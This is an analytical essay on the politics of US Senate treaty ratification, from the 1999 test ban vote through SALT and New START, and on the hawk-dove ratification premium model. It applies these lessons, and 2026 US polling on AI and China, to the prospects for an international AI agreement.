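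In the spring of 1999, the Republican senator Jon Kyl and a few colleagues began lining up votes against the treaty. The Center for Security Policy, a conservative think tank, supplied them with research. Bower writes that they worked in secret and that Byron Dorgan, the treaty's most committed supporter in the Senate, did not know how much opposition they had gathered.

Dorgan and outside groups were meanwhile increasing public pressure for a vote. Blog for Iowa's *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2009) describes a July 20 press briefing where nine senators from both parties pointed to the treaty's popularity. All 45 Democratic senators signed a letter that day demanding hearings. Dorgan threatened to sit on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" and disrupt business until Republicans scheduled a vote.

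At the end of September, Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, suddenly agreed to a quick vote, with only ten hours of debate and tight restrictions on amendments. Democrats had demanded a vote so loudly that they could hardly refuse, and their leader, Tom Daschle, expected public opinion to win over moderate Republicans. About a week before the vote, the American Institute of Physics counted seven Republican supporters, 15 fewer than Clinton needed.

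Most of what had helped earlier treaties was now weak or missing, with the military's endorsement the main exception. According to the Arms Control Association, a group that supports arms treaties, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and several of his predecessors joined a White House rally for the treaty on October 6. But The Washington Post had just reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure Russia was complying. The directors of the US nuclear weapons laboratories gave the treaty only hesitant support. Lugar, who had persuaded colleagues to accept the chemical weapons treaty, opposed this one, and Kyl became the specialist Republicans followed.

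Bower also faults the White House. Clinton's negotiators had not involved Senate Republicans in the talks, and under pressure from other countries they had given up terms that might have reassured the Republicans, including an easy way to leave the treaty after ten years. Clinton called the treaty a top priority but put no senior cabinet member in charge of winning votes for it.

Leading senators from both parties tried to postpone the vote on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, most likely until 2001. USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) reports that even John Warner, a Republican who opposed the treaty, wanted to avoid a vote. The effort failed on October 13, and the Senate rejected the treaty that evening by 51 votes to 48. Four Republicans voted for it, down from seven who had supported it a week earlier. Dannheisser (1999) noted in *Senate Rejection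 of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* that this was the first arms control agreement the Senate had rejected in the nuclear age.

Better preparation might not have saved the treaty. Clinton's impeachment trial had ended only eight months earlier, and Bower believes that many conservatives saw the vote as another way to punish a president they despised. Clinton would have needed more than 20 Republican votes even if every Democrat had voted for the treaty.

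The parties were closer on nuclear testing than the treaty vote suggests. International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* found that Republicans who had voted against the treaty still wanted the United States to continue its own moratorium on tests. They would not accept a permanent promise to other countries, much as most Republican voters in 2026 wanted domestic AI rules but not international coordination.

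### How the treaties ended

Large majorities in the Senate did not make treaties permanent. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002 so that the United States could build missile defenses, 30 years after the Senate had approved it by 88 votes to 2. Donald Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it, an accusation Barack Obama's administration had also made. The Acronym Institute's *US Senate Approves Moscow Treaty, March 6* records that during the 2003 debate over that treaty, senators rejected, by 50 votes to 44, an amendment that would have required the Senate's approval before a president could leave it.

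Republican presidents signed the ABM and INF treaties, and Republican presidents later withdrew from them. Each treaty survived three changes of party in the White House and ended after the fourth, whereas Trump abandoned Obama's Iran deal and the Paris Agreement, which Obama had joined, after the first. Even New START, which most Republican senators had opposed, remained in force throughout Trump's first term, although he did not extend it. Biden extended it for five years in 2021.

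This is encouraging for supporters of an AI treaty, but the arms control treaties differed from the Iran and Paris agreements in more than their legal form. Each one limited the weapons of America's main rival, which gave Republicans a reason to keep it besides Senate approval. An AI treaty might last for the same reason if it visibly restrained China.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported informal understanding that Russia and the United States would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked about a new agreement. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, while the United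 States wanted a better agreement that included China.

In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that US-Russia arms control talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but a shared aim of this kind does not limit any weapons.

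Partisanship only partly explains why the treaties ended. Russia's conduct and China's growing arsenal would have made them harder to keep anyway. But judging by the 1999 and 2010 Senate votes, any future president, especially a Democrat, would have difficulty finding 67 votes for a replacement.

### Did it help that few people were paying attention?

Just before the New START vote in December 2010, a Pew survey found that 52 percent of Americans had heard only a little about the treaty and 31 percent had heard nothing, though most supported it. Kreps and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that voters do not consider arms control especially important. Senators could therefore follow an expert from the other party, or trade their vote for a concession, without much fear of losing an election over it.

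Low public attention also protected senators who voted against treaties. In 1999, Republicans could reject the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which was popular, because few voters were likely to punish them for it. When the public isn't paying attention, insiders decide, and the most trusted insider may be an opponent of arms control like Jon Kyl rather than a supporter like Richard Lugar.

Public pressure sometimes created demand for arms control, which insiders then met. By the early 1960s, many Americans feared radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, and some were protesting the tests. Kennedy's treaty ended the American and Soviet tests that produced most of the fallout but let the military continue testing underground. Campaigners helped put the issue on the agenda, but the Joint Chiefs had more influence over the treaty's terms.

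Miller, writing in 1984 during the nuclear freeze movement's campaign to halt the arms race, thought public opinion could occasionally drive arms control but could not support it consistently. Americans feared both nuclear war and the Soviet Union, and the politics depended on which fear was stronger at the time. Treaty opponents could also mobilize people. By 1979, public opposition to SALT II had grown so visible that even senators who liked the treaty were glad to avoid a vote. People who fear both advanced AI and a Chinese lead in AI could swing the same way.

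The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more hopeful example for campaigners. In 1996, Clinton's team treated it as an easy win and made little effort. Republican support fell after Bob Dole, the party's presidential candidate and a former supporter of the treaty, expressed doubts about it, and Clinton had to withdraw it. The following year, Clinton promoted the treaty in the State of the Union address and his officials lobbied senators. Peace groups, religious organizations and business executives joined in, and ordinary supporters wrote letters and made phone calls. A poll commissioned by supporters showed that the treaty was popular in both parties. According to Bower, many Republican senators worried that rejecting it would make their party look as if it favored poison gas. Dole and Lott eventually supported it.

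The 1997 campaign for the chemical weapons treaty gave Republicans several reasons to vote for it. Retired generals and former Republican officials endorsed the treaty, Clinton made concessions, and public campaigning made opposition politically riskier. In 1999, Dorgan's side had a popular cause but far fewer such endorsements and concessions. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Republican presidents had negotiated the 1997 treaty and the chemical industry lobbied for it, as chemical companies faced economic penalties if the United States stayed out. An AI treaty that restricted trade with countries outside it might give AI companies a similar reason to want the United States to join.

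AI is already too familiar for campaigners to reproduce the obscurity of New START. Most people would still know little about the terms of a particular AI agreement, so military officials and a few expert senators could greatly influence whether it passed. A mass campaign can make senators take up the subject, but its organizers need to know how senators will vote before demanding a decision. Dorgan and his allies got their vote on the test ban treaty in 1999, but the Senate rejected the treaty and has not voted on it since.

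## Why do hawks find it easier than doves to win approval for restraint?

Senators find a dove's arms treaty harder to trust than a hawk's, because a dove puts more weight on reducing arms and their cost and might have wanted to cut weapons anyway. A hawk puts more weight on military strength against rivals. George W. Bush, whom Washington saw as a hawk, won a unanimous Senate vote for a nuclear arms treaty in 2003 and offered senators almost nothing in return. Barack Obama, seen as a dove, promised about $85 billion to modernize the nuclear arsenal while trying to get a similar treaty, New START, through the Senate in 2010. Doves can still win approval, usually by spending more on defense outside the treaty. Kreps and colleagues call this extra cost the ratification premium, and they expect it to rise as the parties move apart.

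### Why a dove's signature proves little

Richard Nixon had spent much of his career attacking communists, so few Americans suspected him of weakness when he visited Beijing in 1972. Kreps and colleagues think Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat Nixon beat in 1968, could have gone too, but would have had to give up more to win support for the trip. They therefore consider the common saying that only Nixon could go to China half right.

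Doves find it harder to win approval partly because most senators don't see the intelligence a president receives about whether a rival is likely to keep a treaty, so they have to rely on someone else's judgment. They can learn something from the president's decision to sign, but how much depends on what the president already wanted. A hawk who dislikes cutting weapons would sign only if the rival seemed likely to comply, whereas a dove might sign either way.

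Kreps and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model. They write the value that a politician sees in a given level of military effort as

U = (1 - m) + g × m/(m + f)

Here m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, f is the same share for its rival, and g is the politician's hawkishness. The first part, 1 - m, is what remains for everything else. The second part is the country's share of what the two countries are competing for, multiplied by how much the politician cares about it.

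Adding a little to m takes the same amount away from everything else and brings a benefit of g × f/(m + f)² for each unit added. The benefit shrinks as m grows, so the politician wants to stop where it equals the cost of 1. That gives (m + f)² = g × f, and the preferred effort is

m = √(g × f) - f

In an invented example, the rival spends 0.1 and the country spends 0.2. A moderate with g = 0.9 wants to spend √0.09 - 0.1 = 0.2, which is what the country spends now. A dove with g = 0.625 wants to spend √0.0625 - 0.1 = 0.15. The dove therefore wants to cut military effort by a quarter even if the rival cuts nothing.

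Now suppose a dovish president signs a treaty that lowers the country's effort from 0.2 to 0.15 and the rival's from 0.1 to 0.09, the kind of lopsided bargain critics accuse doves of making. The rival may comply, or it may cheat and stay at 0.1. The table gives the value of each outcome to the president, to the senator whose vote would complete the two-thirds majority, and to a hawkish senator who specializes in defense. Values are comparable only within a row.

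| | Hawkishness (g) | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.625 | 1.2167 | 1.2406 | 1.2250 |
| Deciding senator | 0.9 | 1.4000 | 1.4125 | 1.3900 |
| Defense specialist | 1.5 | 1.8000 | 1.7875 | 1.7500 |

The president prefers the treaty to no treaty even if the rival cheats, so the deciding senator can't infer from the president's signature whether the rival will comply. That senator wants the treaty only if the rival complies, and would vote for it only if they thought the chance of compliance was at least 44 percent.

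A president as hawkish as the deciding senator (g = 0.9) would have signed only if the rival was going to comply. The hawk's advantage is that the senator could then vote yes based on the signature alone. But a president as hawkish as the specialist (g = 1.5) would never have signed this treaty. Before Donald Trump's first summit with North Korea, *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) raised the possibility that a hawk might find it easy to win support at home for a deal but be unwilling to make the concessions needed to get one.

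### What a bought endorsement reveals

A dovish president can seek an endorsement from the specialist, who knows as much as the president about whether the rival will comply. The endorsement would reassure the deciding senator because the specialist is so hawkish. But in this example the specialist dislikes the treaty even if the rival complies, so the president has to win the endorsement with a side payment, which is a concession on something outside the treaty.

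An endorsement that the president has openly bought can still be informative, because the size of the payment indicates whether the treaty is safe. If the rival is going to comply, the specialist loses 0.0125 from the treaty, and a payment of that size is enough to win the endorsement. If the rival is going to cheat, the specialist loses 0.05, four times as much. The deciding senator knows both figures, so when the specialist accepts a small payment, the senator can conclude that the treaty is safe, since the specialist would have demanded far more to endorse a dangerous one.

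The president's own gains support the same conclusion. A treaty that the rival keeps is worth 0.024 to the president, nearly twice the 0.0125 payment that the specialist requires. A treaty that the rival violates is worth only 0.008, so a president who knew that the rival would cheat would lose by making the payment.

This works only if senators can see the concession made for the endorsement. If it were secret, they couldn't tell whether the endorsement took a small concession or a large one. Kreps and colleagues also expect the concession to be extra defense effort in an area the treaty doesn't cover. A specialist who endorsed an arms treaty in return for a new highway would look corrupt and be less convincing on national security.

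The president could try paying the deciding senator directly, but that would cost more. This senator doesn't know whether the treaty is safe, so the payment would have to be larger than a president with an unsafe treaty would be willing to make.

Without side payments, a dovish president can either negotiate a modest treaty that the specialist would endorse anyway or sign a more ambitious one and risk rejection. Senators sometimes have to reject ambitious treaties, because otherwise doves would bring them unsafe ones too. Securing the specialist's endorsement with a side payment removes the risk of losing the vote and allows deeper cuts. In the article's proofs, Kreps and colleagues show that the president's best treaty in this case is the one that somebody halfway between the president and the specialist in hawkishness would choose.

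### Why polarization raises the price

Senators from the other party may also gain from denying the president a victory. Suppose this is worth 0.01 to each of the two senators in the example. The president must then give the specialist 0.0225 for a safe treaty instead of 0.0125, which uses up nearly all of the president's gain of 0.024. The deciding senator now needs an 89 percent chance of compliance, up from 44 percent. If denying the president a victory were worth 0.012, the president would be better off giving the specialist nothing.

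Growing disagreement about defense has the same effect as growing partisanship. In the model, a senator who wants the president to fail behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator who doesn't. Observers can't easily tell them apart, and a president who needs their votes may not care which is which.

When winning Senate approval would take too many concessions, a president may bypass the Senate, as Obama did with the Iran nuclear deal, and accept that a successor can easily drop the agreement. Polarization can therefore weaken an American commitment even if the president who makes it is sincere.

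A mass campaign on AI could make it either harder or easier for a Democratic president to win Senate approval for an agreement. If AI safety became a Democratic cause, Republican senators would gain more by defeating the agreement. If the campaign had won over Republican voters, those senators might lose something by defeating it. Kreps and colleagues leave voters out of their model because few people follow arms control closely, so the model can't show which effect would be larger.

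### SALT I and SALT II

Kreps and colleagues test their argument on two pairs of treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic president. The first pair came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. In SALT I, signed in 1972, Nixon agreed to limit each side to two missile defense sites and to limit the building of new long-range missile launchers for five years.

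Democrats held a majority in the Senate, but Nixon worried more about hawks in both parties. The Joint Chiefs of Staff demanded new weapons at the last minute, and Nixon agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Hawks give up very little in a concession like this, because they want the weapons themselves. Nixon had already asked Congress for more Trident money, and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later said that the administration had been "determined to do [it] anyway".

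Senator Henry Jackson, the leading Democratic hawk, objected that SALT I left the Soviet Union with more missiles than the United States. Nixon backed Jackson's amendment calling for equality in the next agreement, and Jackson accepted that promise. According to a Defense Department history, Nixon also let Jackson choose the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny. The Republican right was less of a threat. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, expected trouble from it but observed that its members "have nowhere else to go."

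Jimmy Carter had no such protection. He had promised in his inaugural address to work toward eliminating all nuclear weapons, and then canceled the B-1 bomber. When he signed SALT II in June 1979, opponents could present it as another retreat by a president who was soft on defense. Just after the 1978 elections, Madeleine Albright, then a National Security Council aide, had calculated that the White House would need every vote it had plus 20 of 24 undecided senators to get the treaty approved.

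The Joint Chiefs supported SALT II after Carter made concessions to them, but he found it harder to get a senator to endorse it. Rowny resigned just before the signing. Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, had helped Carter with the Panama Canal treaties, but he was now planning to run for president and came out against SALT II in late June.

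That left Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat whose views on military matters influenced his colleagues. Nunn offered to support the treaty in return for a much larger defense budget. In August, he and two other senators asked for increases of at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while Carter had requested 3 percent. Kissinger, now out of office, wanted a similar bargain. Time's *Kissinger's testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus* reports that he advised the Senate to delay approval unless the administration produced a new military program.

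Carter resisted for months. Three senators who favored deeper disarmament had warned that building up weapons outside the treaty would violate its spirit, and White House staff worried about seeming to buy votes during high inflation. On December 12, Carter announced an increase of about 4 percent. Nunn was still not completely satisfied and joined 18 other senators in a letter about America's declining military position. Carter (1979) replied in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* and welcomed their praise for the administration's five-year defense plan.

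The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan about a week later. On January 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay the treaty, though he still considered it in the country's interest (White House, 1980). In the model's terms, the invasion made senators much less confident that the treaty was safe, and no defense budget Carter could offer would have made up for that.

Carter may have come closer to winning approval for SALT II than people usually remember. Kreps and colleagues cite political scientist Dan Caldwell's judgment that the Senate would have approved the treaty in the second half of August. Nobody can check this, but it fits Nunn's behavior. As late as December, Nunn was reportedly leaning toward the treaty, and he voted against releasing a committee report that condemned it.

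However, Nunn does not fit the model perfectly. The model implies that an endorser less hawkish than the deciding senator would not need anything in return for support, and a standard measure of how liberal or conservative each senator's voting record was puts Nunn slightly to the left of the deciding senator. Researchers have no direct measure of hawkishness, and the mismatch probably arises because this one covers all kinds of votes, while Nunn was more hawkish on defense than on other subjects.

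### The Moscow Treaty and New START

The second pair is a closer match because the two treaties had similar terms. Bush negotiated the Moscow Treaty in about five months and signed it in 2002. It required each side to reduce its deployed long-range nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within a decade. New START set a lower limit of 1,550, but it counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it carried. By some estimates, the Moscow Treaty's cuts were deeper.

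Bush had invaded Afghanistan and was preparing for war in Iraq when the treaty went to the Senate, so hardly anyone suspected him of signing it out of fondness for disarmament. Democrats who wanted a stronger treaty preferred this one to none. A hawk who signs an arms treaty can often count on the doves' votes without making concessions to them.

Obama needed at least nine Republican votes. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy in the White House at the time, told Kreps that legislators "did not trust that Obama had made the best, smartest deal he could." The Republican senator Jeff Sessions argued that someone who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons could not negotiate effectively about them, which is close to the model's central idea.

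Republican senators left the bargaining over New START mostly to Jon Kyl, who had organized the defeat of the test ban treaty in 1999. Officials had at least 30 exchanges with Kyl between August 2009 and November 2010. Obama submitted the treaty to the Senate in May 2010 with a promise of $80 billion to modernize nuclear weapons and the facilities that maintain them. After Republicans did well in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, for a total of about $85 billion over ten years. He also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit American missile defenses.

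Kyl withdrew support anyway. Obama kept offering the whole package and found another endorser in Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican who was also more conservative than the deciding senator. Former secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents published an article supporting the treaty, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs also spoke in support. The treaty then passed with six votes to spare.

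Kyl's role shows that a president can make concessions and get nothing in return. In the model, the president makes one offer, the specialist accepts or rejects it, and the president delivers the concession only if the treaty is approved. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that real senators can keep asking for more after the president has signed the treaty. Senators can also change their minds.

A simpler explanation for Obama's success is that some senators may have wanted the modernization money for its own sake and voted for the treaty to get it, whether or not Corker had reassured them that it was safe. Kreps and colleagues separate the two explanations in their main proof by assuming that the payment benefits only the endorser, but the two are very hard to tell apart in the Senate. The difference matters because senators who vote for the money might also accept an unsafe treaty.

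Neither pair isolates the effect of the president's reputation. Relations with Moscow were improving when the Senate considered SALT I and fairly good when it considered the Moscow Treaty, but they worsened during the debate over SALT II, and Russia had invaded Georgia two years before New START. A hawk would probably have faced more questions in 1979 or 2010 too. The best evidence for the ratification premium is therefore what people said and demanded at the time, rather than the difference in votes. Nunn and Kyl both demanded defense policy concessions in return for their support, and each asked for more than the president wanted to give.

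Because of this bargaining, doves reduce military effort less than their treaties suggest. Voters hear about the treaty but rarely about the submarines or laboratories funded in exchange for support. A Democratic president can therefore spend heavily on weapons to get a treaty approved and still be seen as a dove.

### Do voters trust hawks more?

Senators' behavior could reflect Washington habits more than a general distrust of doves. Mattes and Weeks (2018) looked for the same pattern among ordinary people in an experiment with 1,200 Americans in spring 2017. Participants read about an imaginary president in 2027 who faced a tense dispute with China in the Arctic. The researchers randomly described the president as a hawk or a dove and, separately, as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the participants read that the president had withdrawn troops and canceled military exercises, and the other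 half read that nothing had changed.

Withdrawing raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove but only 12 for a hawk, giving the hawk an advantage of 23 points. The president's party varied independently of whether the president was a hawk or a dove, so the gap can't come from people assuming that the hawk was a Republican.

Mattes and Weeks then told participants how China had responded. If China took advantage of the withdrawal, both kinds of president lost support, but the dove lost much more. If China responded in a friendly way, people rewarded the hawk and still punished the dove. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) identifies two reasons for the hawk's advantage. People were more confident that a hawk's gesture was wise, the same reasoning Kreps and colleagues attribute to senators. They also saw a hawk who made peace as a moderate.

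The imaginary president gave something up before China had promised anything in return. Voters might judge a dove less harshly if the dove had secured a signed agreement with inspections. Participants had also just read a clear description of a politician they had never heard of, whereas real voters already have strong feelings about the president. Kreps and colleagues suspect that polarization now reduces a hawk's reward, because many voters will disapprove of anything a president from the other party does.

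Americans were also generally more opposed to reconciliation when the other country's leader was a hawk, because they doubted that the other side would keep its word. *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (Mattes and Weeks, Good Authority, 2020) reports this result from a follow-up with 1,455 people in November 2019.

### When a dove does better

Making peace also takes a leader who wants it, and hawks often don't. Goldfien's *To Agree or Not to Agree* (International Security, 2025) describes a trade-off between the hawk's credibility at home and the dove's motivation to reach a deal. Which matters more depends on whether the leader has to face voters.

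Goldfien agrees with the earlier research that in a democracy, credibility matters more and hawks have the advantage. In an autocracy, the public can't remove the leader, so a dove can pursue an agreement without first persuading everyone that it is safe. Senior officials may be able to remove an autocrat, but they usually know a lot about foreign affairs, so they have less need to rely on the leader's reputation to judge whether a deal is safe.

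Goldfien finds this combination of a hawkish elected leader and a dovish autocrat at the end of the Cold War. Ronald Reagan's record as an anti-communist helped win American support for arms control. Mikhail Gorbachev, who did not have to fear an election, replaced hard-line officials and pressed for one agreement after another. The peace between Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s followed the same pattern, with Menachem Begin as the hawkish elected leader and Anwar Sadat as the dovish autocrat.

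The foreign leaders in these cases also saw some value in dealing with a hawk. When Nixon met Gorbachev in July 1986, he advised him not to wait for a more dovish American president, and Gorbachev apparently needed little persuading. After Reagan's death, Gorbachev wrote that the most important thing had been that Reagan "had the trust of the American people." This bears on whether other states will rely on an American promise, because a partner may prefer a tougher negotiator who can win Senate approval to a friendlier one who can't.

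Goldfien chose two cases in which a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove reached agreement, so the cases can't show that other combinations would have failed. They illustrate how the theory might work more than they test it. The Soviet Union was also in economic decline, which gave Gorbachev a strong reason to cut military spending whoever was US president. Goldfien accepts that someone still needs to compare success rates across many rivalries.

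Clare argues in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* that hawkish opponents at home can help a dove as well as burden one. A rival that would rather deal with the dove than with a hawkish successor has a reason to offer better terms, because a dove who comes home with nothing may lose office. A dove could get better terms from the rival in this way and still have to give senators the ratification premium on the same treaty.

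A relatively hawkish American president might find it easier to persuade Americans to accept an agreement with China, but Goldfien concludes that the emergence of a dovish leader in Beijing could be just as important. American campaigners have little influence over who leads China.

### Who would endorse an AI agreement, and at what price?

Neither Kreps and colleagues nor Goldfien proposes an endorser or a side payment for AI. Kreps and colleagues do suggest that their argument might apply to climate change and trade, which are technical enough that most legislators would look for a specialist to follow. The same is clearly true of AI. The model also implies that a specialist would help if other senators considered them well informed and hawkish enough that nobody would expect them to endorse a weak deal.

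More people would have money at stake in an AI agreement than in an arms treaty. Few interest groups lobby on missile limits. Kreps and colleagues warn that when an agreement creates economic winners and losers, more groups want concessions and brief Congress directly, so the president loses some of the information advantage over senators. AI companies already spend heavily on elections, and they know their own systems better than any president does. A single respected senator might not be able to settle whether an agreement was safe.

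Offering hawks more military spending in return for their support could also be harder with AI. Arms treaties limited particular weapons, which left presidents free to spend more on others, and Moscow does not seem to have objected to the increases that Carter and Obama offered. But Kreps and colleagues recognize that a rival might back out if the added spending made its own restraint unsafe. Military AI may rely on the same chips and models that an agreement would restrict. If a president won over hawks by promising to expand military AI, China could reasonably question whether the United States was still giving anything up.

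Some of the agreement's own supporters might object as well. Some senators told Carter that SALT II was not worth building more weapons, and that was when no large movement was watching the negotiations. People who had marched to slow AI down might be even less willing to accept a faster military program to win the last few votes.

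## Does rivalry with China unite the parties, and behind what?

Rivalry with China has united the parties in Congress behind measures that hold China back, above all limits on the sale of advanced chips. Voters are less united, partly because pollsters ask them the harder question of whether to accept stricter rules or a slower pace at home if China might get ahead. In September and November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to keep discussing the risks of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to Trump's treasury secretary, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these agreements limits how powerful an AI system either country may build.

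### What Congress agrees on

Foreign policy is becoming more partisan, but Myrick names technological competition with rival powers as one area where Republicans and Democrats in Congress still cooperate. National defense is another, since legislators rarely gain votes by arguing for a smaller military. The main votes of recent years mostly fit this pattern.

| Measure | Vote | Support by party |
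|---|---|---|
| CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidized chip factories in the United States | Senate 64–33, House 243–187, July 2022 | Nearly all Democrats, 17 Republican senators and 24 Republican representatives |
| House select committee on competition with China | House 365–65, January 2023 | All Republicans who voted and 146 Democrats |
| Annual defense bill, with limits on American investment in Chinese AI | House 312–112, Senate 77–20, December 2025 | Majorities of both parties |
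| Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to chips that Chinese customers rent over the internet | House 369–22, January 2026 | Large majorities of both parties |

The CHIPS Act is the exception. Its supporters constantly argued that the country had to compete with China, but most Republicans voted against spending the money. The select committee, the bill on rented chips, and the defense bill's limits on investment in Chinese AI all cost American taxpayers little, although the defense bill as a whole authorized far more money than the CHIPS Act.

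Limits on chip exports have also lasted through a change of party in the White House. Joe Biden's administration introduced the first broad controls in October 2022. Trump kept most of the restrictions on China, although he dropped a Biden rule that would have rationed chips to much of the rest of the world and agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions on China again, extending them to chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ten months earlier, the House had voted to give the department clearer authority over rented chips.

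The sharper disagreement has been between Congress and the White House. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia and White House officials opposed the requirement, and negotiators left it out of the final bill two months later. Administration officials have also disagreed with each other. AsiaOne reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down earlier differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over how strict the chip limits should be.

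A policy that both parties support can therefore outlast the president who began it, as supporters of an AI agreement hope theirs would. But these measures restrain a rival without requiring any American company to train or release its models more carefully. The companies that lose sales because of the measures are also a small part of the economy.

### How the same rivalry supports opposite policies

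Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, described AI as a race with China as early as the fall of 2016, according to ArcaMax. On that view, the argument against restraint is that if the United States slowed down alone, China would take the lead and the most dangerous systems would still be built, by a government that Americans trust less. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump gave this reason for rejecting a slowdown in September 2026, when even some leaders of AI companies were asking for one. In July he had told an audience in Washington that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win. Period," the South China Morning Post reported.

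Appeals to rivalry with China have not always worked. Cruz wanted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, partly so that American companies could move faster than Chinese ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this proposal from a budget bill. Republicans who readily vote to keep chips from China may not support freeing American companies from rules.

Rivalry with China can also justify regulating AI companies. The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief could give China overnight what export controls are meant to deny it for years, so even a senator who cares only about beating China has good reason to make companies protect their weights. The rivalry also supports government testing. If officials want to know whether a model could help an enemy attack a power grid, they have to test it before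 release, while it can still be withheld. Bessent told CNBC that "dangerous" Chinese models were already being used in cyberattacks. He concluded that American laboratories had to stay ahead, but the same fact supports testing what attackers could do with American models.

These reasons justify security, secrecy and denial, but an international agreement also requires some openness. Inspectors from one country would need some access to the other's data centers, and two governments that set up a channel for AI incidents would have to be willing to admit when one happens. A legislator who has spent years warning about Chinese spies may find those terms hard to defend, however worried they are about losing control of AI.

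### What voters say when they have to choose

Americans broadly want their country to lead in AI, but Republicans care about it more. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing the technology. Fourteen percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats said it was not too important or not important at all. Opinions differed even more by age than by party. Among people under 30, 26 percent rated U.S. leadership as highly important, compared with 56 percent of those 65 and over.

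The argument about a lost lead also depends on the United States being ahead, which many people don't believe. In the same survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI and 12 percent thought the United States was. Steve Daines, a Republican senator from Montana, thinks the United States has the more capable models but is behind in putting AI to use. Someone who believes China is already ahead might want the United States to speed up, or might see less to lose by slowing down.

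The September AP-NORC survey helps explain why the parties differ over competing with China. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans considered technological innovation a high priority, so the difference is not simply that Republicans were keener on new technology. Slightly under half of all adults thought competing with China was highly important, far fewer than said the same about keeping AI under human control.

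Unlike these questions, a May 2026 Politico poll forced a choice between safety and leading, as described in *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda*. Among 2024 Trump voters who did not identify with his MAGA movement, 54 percent wanted AI to be safe and well regulated even if that meant China developed it faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42 percent choosing safety and 42 percent choosing to develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Politico reported the results of this question only for Trump voters, so they show a division within the Republican coalition but not how far that coalition stood from Kamala Harris's voters.

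Only 13 percent of Trump voters thought the government should leave AI to the market, and about three quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. Dean Ball, lead author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that most Republican voters did not think leaving AI unregulated would be best. He also thought the figures showed a wish for moderation, since people did not want to shut AI development down.

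In September Politico asked about a more serious danger. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to value keeping the lead. These views can be consistent, because a person can see a real possibility of disaster and still think it small, or think that a slowdown in one country would not prevent it.

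Other pollsters have found more support for rules. In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the lead might pass to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, though they were clearly less enthusiastic than Democrats. In the firm's March 2025 survey, most voters in both parties also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. So voters share the goal that Congress has been pursuing, but many would still give up some of the lead for safety.

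How much people seem to care about winning also depends on the answers a survey offers. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public agrees AI is a contest the country must win, based on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people. But only 37 percent of respondents rated American leadership as "critical", according to ArcaMax, so RAND's majority presumably includes people who chose a milder answer.

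Together, the polls suggest that mentioning China makes AI more divisive among voters. When *Trump and AI* asked people to choose between safety and innovation without mentioning China, the parties were only 7 points apart. They were 20 points apart on the importance of leading in Pew's survey, and about as far apart on international coordination in the Fox poll. The comparison is rough because the wording also differs in other ways. A better test would ask half of a sample a question that mentions China and the other half the same question without China.

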